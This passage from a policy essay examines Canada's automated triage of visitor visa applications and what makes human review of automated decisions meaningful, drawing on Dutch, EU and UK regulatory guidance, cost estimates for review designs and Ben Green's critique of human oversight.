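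Another applicant wanted her parents to visit before she gave birth in November, after officers had refused them once. In its assessment, IRCC rates the triage system's effect on people's rights as "little to no impact" and describes refusals as reversible. A court ruling a year and a half later would not have brought her parents to Canada in time. The study can't show that triage caused any of these refusals or delays. According to the study, guesswork could lead applicants to tailor their applications to rumours, which would give officers more to verify.

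Even excellent evidence about a tool might not win an individual case. In the hypothetical experiment with the teacher's file, 30 of the 100 officers who saw no rating refused her, as did 45 of the 100 who saw a high-risk rating. If the rating never made an officer more lenient, it caused 15 of those 45 refusals, and the other 30 would have happened anyway. The chance that the rating caused any one refusal in the second group is therefore one in three. For the rating to be more likely than not the cause, it would have to more than double the number of refusals.

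A court might not require proof that the rating changed the result. Proof that the officer relied on something improper could be enough. But the teacher would need some record of that reliance, and all 45 officers could give the same reasons, such as her lack of foreign travel. A judge could overturn a refusal if the officer ignored her house and husband. If the officers mentioned both and still found her ties too weak, the judge would struggle to tell which officers the rating had influenced.

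### Why has the court's caseload grown?

The Federal Court's immigration caseload rose from about 6,400 cases in 2020 to more than 28,000 in 2025. The rise began abruptly. According to Global News, the 2020 figure was in line with the previous decade, but the court received 9,700 cases in 2021. It received about 6,600 in the first quarter of 2026, slightly below the 2025 pace. Immigration made up 86% of the court's cases in 2025, and the court has 44 judges.

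Jacqueline Bonisteel, an Ottawa lawyer, partly blames automation. Five years ago, she said, a refusal might be brief but gave some sense that an officer had engaged with the evidence. Now she sees the same "canned lines" in almost every case. Taous Ait, the immigration minister's press secretary, disputes this and points to higher application volumes, more decisions and a limited number of places for immigrants. Bonisteel agrees that demand and tighter immigration levels could explain part of it.

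Automation alone doesn't easily explain the timing. Chinook had reached every visa office by July 2019, according to Tao, so it was already in use during the period Bonisteel remembers as better. IRCC didn't extend its visitor visa triage models worldwide until January 2022, after the caseload had started to climb. But the pandemic disrupted visa processing in 2020 and could have delayed any effect of Chinook. Managers may also have pushed officers to work faster once the tools made that possible.

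The department could be right that volume caused the increase, and automation could still have contributed to it, as the lawyers say. If software lets IRCC decide more applications, the department will issue more refusals, and more people will sue even if the quality of each decision stays the same.

The most useful missing figure is the number of lawsuits per refusal. The caseload grew more than fourfold between 2020 and 2025. A fourfold rise in refusals would explain nearly all of that increase, but if refusals only doubled, each one became more than twice as likely to end in court for some other reason. IRCC could calculate this rate for each programme and visa office, leaving out cases about delays, which don't challenge a refusal.

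A higher rate of lawsuits could still mean only that more people had found lawyers. The share of cases that applicants win, including those in which the government agrees to reconsider, would help test this. As more people sued, that share should rise or hold steady if officers had become more careless, but fall if lawyers were just bringing weaker cases. Judges' approach could also change over time, so the comparison would be stronger if independent reviewers graded a random sample of old and new refusals without knowing their dates.

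IRCC introduced the tools in stages, which allows a better test of cause. It began sorting applications from China and India in 2018, and from other countries in 2022. Researchers could check whether overturned refusals rose first in the offices that adopted each tool first. Officers' notes also record when they used Chinook, as in Mehrara's case. If enough refusals from the same period lack that note, reviewers could compare the two groups to see whether officers using Chinook ignored important evidence more often.

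## What must an agency provide for an officer's review to be real?

Judges mostly read the reasons an officer gave, so they rarely learn how long she had to decide or what would have happened to her if she had disagreed with the software. Data protection regulators do ask about working conditions. The strictest European and British rules on automated decisions apply only when no person was meaningfully involved, so regulators have had to explain what counts as meaningful. Their guidance doesn't bind Canada, but a Canadian manager could use most of it.

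### What the regulators ask for

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and the final guidance that July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final version calls for manageable workloads, real authority to override, and monitoring that includes override rates.

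The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, published the report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in September 2025. In May 2026 it turned the report into a list of controls, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*.

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, published *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* as draft guidance in March 2026. It planned to publish a final version that summer and a statutory code in 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. A new body, the Information Commission, has since taken over the ICO's work.

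| Condition | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025 draft | EDPS, 2026 checklist | ICO, 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | May overrule the software, and does so when necessary | Written power to override, and to halt the whole system | Discretion and authority to alter the decision |
| Competence | Knows the subject and broadly how the software works | Training that includes known failures | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks |
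| Information | All relevant facts, including some the software lacks | Plain-language reasoning and confidence scores | The relevant data and factors behind the decision |
| Time | Enough for the decision, with no fixed minimum | A maximum workload for each shift | Not listed |
| Freedom from penalty | No punishment for a mistake | No reprisal for halting the system | Not listed |

The two gaps in the British column are surprising. In 2019 the same regulator said that reviewers must be confident they won't be penalised for overriding a system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The 2026 list is explicitly incomplete, so an agency could read both conditions into it. But an agency could also meet all five British criteria while giving its officers only two minutes per file.

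The regulators also disagree about what to test. The EDPS report defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of decisions. The British draft's test is what the person can do and does in each case. An officer could pass the British test on every file and never catch an error. The EDPS definition avoids that problem, but nobody can apply it to a single refusal, because it takes many cases to see whether officers improve decisions. An agency therefore needs to give officers the right conditions on each file and also measure their results across many files.

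Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, has applied its test to a process much like visa sorting. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its investigation of recruitment software, describes a manager who sees each job applicant rated red, amber or green. She has been trained to review everyone, but in practice she reads the green applications and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button. It adds that review must cover every candidate, and its draft guidance says spot checks aren't enough.

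Unlike the recruiter, visa offices often spend more time on applications that a tool rates as high risk. Officers using Britain's former streaming tool had about three times as long for a Red application as for a Green one. But an office with too few staff and a menu of standard refusal paragraphs could easily start giving high-risk applications less time instead.

Most of the employers in that investigation believed that their software only supported decisions. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an ICO impact assessment, gives similarly reassuring self-reports: 84% of organisations using AI say they check its output, and only 2% report no oversight. These figures don't show how many of the checks could have changed a decision.

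Getting this wrong can lead to a large fine. Biçer (2026) reports in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* that the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to deactivate drivers' accounts between 2020 and 2022 without properly informing the drivers or letting them challenge the decision. Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says people now take part in such decisions.

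### Knowing enough to disagree

An agency can easily give officers formal authority over decisions. Canadian visa officers already have it, since they make every refusal and can overturn an automated approval. But that authority is worth less if officers can't use it. The Dutch draft describes a hypothetical manager who receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the software has named the wrong person, but nobody has shown her how to correct the record.

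In the Dutch draft, the test of competence is whether the reviewer could make the decision without the algorithm. An agency can check this directly, and the EDPS checklist recommends doing so from time to time. This check will matter more as agencies hire officers who have only ever worked from summaries.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced reviewers. The EDPS report describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

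The British and Dutch regulators differ most on what information a reviewer needs, as their examples about lateness show. In the British example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The regulator counts this as meaningful involvement, although the manager has only confirmed what the system recorded. In the Dutch example, software marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day, which the system hadn't recorded.

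The Dutch standard is better for visas because, as the Allegheny hotline suggests, people correct software best when they have facts it lacks. In the case of the retired teacher from Nairobi, the officer would have to open the deeds to her house, not just confirm that a score or summary follows from the data that went into it. This standard costs more because somebody has to read the documents.

Explaining a recommendation more fully is a poor substitute for giving the officer more facts. The EDPS report cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Their choices were significantly less accurate when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. A page reference is safer because it directs the officer to the evidence without giving reasons to accept a conclusion.

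### Two minutes a file

If an officer has to finish 200 files in a seven-hour day, each file gets 2.1 minutes, with no allowance for breaks or slow computers. If 20 of the files need ten minutes each, the other 180 get about 73 seconds each.

Immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed pointed New Canadian Media to internal IRCC figures suggesting that Canadian officers spend less than two minutes per application. The figures covered all temporary resident applications, including those from students and workers, not just visitor visas. Ziaie Moayyed also represented Fatemah Mehrara, whose lawyers' estimate of the time the officer spent on her application didn't persuade the Federal Court.

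The claim is therefore based on a lawyer's reading of internal figures, not on timing officers at work. It is plausible, since an officer overseas described a three-minute limit years earlier. But the average includes files that are quick because software has already approved eligibility, as it did for about a third of applications in the early years of Canada's triage system. If those files took no time and the overall average was two minutes, the rest would still average only three minutes each.

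None of the three regulators would say whether that is too short. According to the Dutch draft, no single amount of time suits every decision. It suggests going through the process with reviewers several times to see how long they need. IRCC could do this in a week or two by giving ten experienced officers 50 random files each, with no targets to meet. It could then set the daily workload based on how long they took. At ten minutes a file, the exercise would take about 83 hours of the officers' combined time.

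Giving officers more time for refusals would require fewer extra staff than managers may expect. IRCC refused 717,113 temporary resident visas in 2018. Four more minutes on each would have taken about 47,800 hours, which is the work of 31 full-time officers at 220 seven-hour days a year. Officers could spend the extra minutes between deciding to refuse and sending the letter, since they don't know in advance whom they will refuse.

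Extra time helps only if officers use it to look for evidence. According to the EDPS report, staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme were formally responsible for reviewing debt notices, but many processed them without a proper review because internal targets rewarded volume. More time per notice wouldn't have helped much while those targets remained.

### What happens to an officer who disagrees?

Polish job-centre clerks had formal authority to change the software's profiles but hardly ever did. The Dutch draft gives some of the reasons. The clerks' handbook stated that the system recorded every change. One client adviser recalled that a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. According to the EDPS report, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

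A manager can produce the same fear without threatening anyone, by checking overrides more often than agreements. Suppose 10% of an officer's decisions are wrong, whether she accepts a tool's rating or overrides it. If her manager reviews every override but only 5% of acceptances, she has a 10% chance of being criticised for an override and a 0.5% chance for an acceptance. Overriding is 20 times as risky for her, although she is no more likely to be wrong when she does it. Britain's visa offices had a milder version of this, since their checks concentrated on decisions that went against the rating.

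The remedy is to check both kinds of decision at the same rate. The Dutch draft also says that officers shouldn't be punished for honest mistakes, but that the agency must still be able to assess the quality of their reviews. It warns that monitoring can discourage reviewers from questioning an algorithm, depending on how managers carry it out and explain it.

### Six designs and what they cost

An agency can also change the officer's screen or add checks around her. The estimates below compare the costs, using invented figures for an office that decides 100,000 applications a year and refuses half of them. If a careful reading takes ten minutes, reading every file once takes about 10.8 full-time officers. The estimates leave out software, management and the work of preparing test files.

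| Design | Assumed extra work | Extra full-time officers |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tier | None, if the office only changes the screen | 0 |
| Record a view before seeing the advice | 30 seconds on every file | 0.5 |
| Equal effort to accept or reject | 10 seconds on every file | 0.2 |
| Second reader for refusals | A full reading of 50,000 files | 5.4 |
| Planted test cases | 1,000 extra files | 0.1 |
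| Blind re-review | 500 files from each of three tiers | 0.2 |

The case for hiding a file's tier from the officer rests on anchoring, the tendency to judge everything against whatever one sees first. In the Dutch draft's example, a red risk score can suggest fraud before the reviewer reads the file. IRCC already hides its tiers, but officers can usually guess which files the software didn't approve. To cut the accuracy of that guess from about 95% to about 80%, IRCC would have to send half of its automatically approved files for full assessment as decoys, and would lose half the time the software saves. Hiding the difference between Tiers 2 and 3 would take less officer time, because officers read all of those files anyway. But the office would have to mix the two tiers, and would lose some of the benefit of giving hard files to experienced staff.

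An officer who decides a case herself needs the applicant's evidence and can do without the software's rating, but an officer who reviews a decision the software has made needs to see the reasoning behind it. If an agency is clear about which job an officer has, it can hide the rating from those who decide cases themselves and mostly avoid conflict with the regulators' demand that reviewers understand the software's output.

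An agency can have the officer read the file and enter a provisional decision before seeing the score or flag. The EDPS report says this can reduce automation bias and gives the example of radiology, where some hospitals encourage doctors to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. The Dutch draft, which calls this cognitive forcing, suggests it as a test.

Having officers record a provisional decision before they see the score produces better data than an override rate. If officers provisionally approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, and after seeing the scores change 50 approvals to refusals and 10 refusals to approvals, the agency knows how many decisions the scores changed and in which direction. It could send the 50 new refusals to another officer. However, a rushed officer may enter anything to get to the next screen, and a stubborn one may defend her first answer against a correct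 fraud warning. The method also can't undo sorting done before the officer opened the file, or help if she read only a summary.

Accepting a recommendation should take an officer as much effort as rejecting it. The Home Office's enforcement tool IPIC requires a reason only for rejection. No study has isolated the effect of that difference, so the argument for equal effort is mostly common sense. An agency could ask for a reason in both cases or in neither. Asking in both is better because the reasons help staff find faults in the software, though some officers will pick whichever reason is listed first.

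Canada's visa officers don't receive recommendations, so for them the useful comparison is between the time it takes to approve and the time it takes to refuse. If a standard paragraph makes refusal quicker, an officer near the end of a long day has a reason to refuse. Requiring each refusal to include one sentence about the applicant's own evidence would remove some of that difference in time.

A real review needs a second reader, which safety engineers call the four-eyes principle. The EDPS report distinguishes a sequential version, in which a colleague confirms or challenges the first decision, from a parallel one, in which two people decide without knowing each other's answer. The parallel version should catch more errors, because a reader who starts from the first decision may repeat its error, as the second officer did in the Afghan applicant's case.

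Suppose 8% of the office's 50,000 refusals are wrong, or 4,000. If independent readers caught half of them, the office would spend about four hours of reading for each wrongful refusal it prevented. If readers who had seen the first decision caught only a tenth, that would rise to about 21 hours. In either case, the two readers may make the same mistake, particularly if both relied on the same faulty summary. The agency also needs a rule for resolving disagreements, and the EDPS checklist includes a documented tie-breaker. To reduce the reading, the agency could give second readers only the refusals in which the first officer changed her provisional view after seeing the tool's output.

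The EDPS report recommends giving reviewers planted test cases, because people who rarely see errors stop looking for them. The Dutch draft calls this mystery shopping. Airport security has used the method for years. Software inserts a fictional weapon into the X-ray image of a bag, and the screener learns at once whether she caught it.

In a visa office, managers could take an old application that officers had approved, delete the applicant's house from the summary, and see which officers find the deeds in the file. With a thousand such files, they could estimate the office's overall catch rate to within about three percentage points. Each officer would see roughly 90 of them, so her own rate would have a margin of about ten points, which is too wide to rank officers with similar rates. That is another reason to use the results to fix the process rather than to discipline officers. Believable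 files take effort to make, but absurd errors would be easy to spot and would inflate everyone's catch rate.

The Dutch draft has a related idea for fraud flags. An agency can add some randomly chosen people to those the software selected, so that investigators can't assume everyone on their list is suspicious. This is fairer to the people the software flags, but it exposes other people to an investigation they would have avoided.

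IRCC's blind check of automated approvals shows that blind re-review is practical. Extending it to approvals and refusals in every tier would show where officers disagree. With 500 files from a tier and a disagreement rate of 8%, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate, but a fixed number of files per tier is more sensible, because 10% may be too few to be informative in a small tier and more than necessary in a very large one.

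Sampling finds errors after the decision, and the EDPS report points out that it doesn't protect people outside the sample. An agency should at least reopen the refusals that the second officer disagreed with. The larger benefit of sampling is that the agency would learn whether the other five designs are working, using a fifth of one officer's time.

### Would a log of overrides help?

Canada's fourth review of its Directive on Automated Decision-Making proposed that departments log overrides, meaning cases in which a person departs from a system's output. It is unclear from the government's description of the amendments it adopted in June 2025 whether logging became mandatory. The 2024 consultation draft required that people be able to override lower-impact systems, but that requirement alone wouldn't oblige departments to record overrides. IRCC's impact assessment for visitor visa triage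 does refer to an override log.

Because Canada's triage software never recommends refusal, a log of overrides would record only the approvals that officers overturned. It would omit the thousands of refusals that officers make in Tiers 2 and 3.

To be useful for refusals, the log would have to cover every decision. For each one, it would need to record what the officer could see, which documents she opened, any provisional view, her final decision and whether a court or colleague later reversed it. Recording agreements as well as disagreements would also make the log less threatening than the one Polish clerks feared. However, the agency would have to monitor officers closely and protect more personal data about applicants.

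Managers would then have to avoid making the override rate a target, because officers could meet it by changing decisions at random. The EDPS checklist lists override frequency among possible performance indicators, alongside error detection. The Dutch draft more sensibly treats the number of rejections as a starting point for further investigation. A very high override rate is also a warning. The EDPS checklist says that a system needing frequent human intervention to work properly shouldn't be in service.

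### Green's objection

Ben Green thinks that better working conditions don't solve the main problem. In his 2022 paper on human oversight, he notes that governments allow many risky tools on the condition that a person oversees them. If people can't reliably do that, the condition protects nobody but still makes the tool look acceptable, so an agency can adopt software it couldn't have defended on its own merits. When something goes wrong, the clerk who signed off is blamed instead of the people who bought or designed the system.

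The EDPS report accepts much of this. It gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsuitable cancer treatments in some cases. Its suppliers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many lacked the time to challenge the system or didn't understand it well enough. The report also uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for people in this position, "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame and protect the technology, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

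Green proposes instead that before an agency uses the tool, it should have to justify using an algorithm for this kind of decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

IRCC could gather such evidence for visa triage by mixing a random half of its Tier 3 applications with ordinary files and comparing the refusal rates of the two halves. With a refusal rate near 50%, roughly 1,600 files in each half would usually be enough to detect a difference of five percentage points. The trial would need little extra reading because officers have to decide these applications anyway.

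Human oversight seems to have worked at the Allegheny hotline. This is a good answer to the view that human review is always useless, but it isn't an objection to Green's proposal, since Allegheny County could have submitted this kind of evidence.

A stronger reply is that his rule requires testing of the new tool but not of the old practice. Officers without software also make inconsistent and biased decisions, and nobody requires an agency to prove they don't. A long approval process would have delayed the risk scores that reduced children's hospital visits in Grimon and Mills's trial. An agency should have to show that officers do better with the tool than without it, which is a fairer standard than showing they catch most of its errors.

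Approval in advance can also fail. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt based on a proposal that didn't mention income averaging. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, had an external advisory group when it used an algorithm to adjust students' grades in 2020, but the EDPS report notes that the group had no power to change the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help, Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements. Like officers, public reviewers need accurate information and the authority to say no.

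Defenders of Canada's approach could add that its rule differs from the policies Green has in mind. Most oversight policies let a tool recommend harmful decisions as long as somebody checks them, while a strong bar on automated refusal forbids the tool from recommending refusal at all, so the officer has less to rubber-stamp. It also gives the applicant a person who can consider an unusual argument, which has some value even if that person is no more accurate than software.

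This is the best defence of the rule, but it doesn't address Green's point about blame. In IRCC's original pilot, a Director General was responsible for the automated approvals, which applicants have no reason to challenge. Applicants do challenge refusals, and those carry the name of an officer who didn't choose the rules, the workload or the queue. IRCC could make the Director General responsible for the sorting too, and require them to explain publicly what the department will do if a blind re-review finds that the sorting leads to wrongful refusals.
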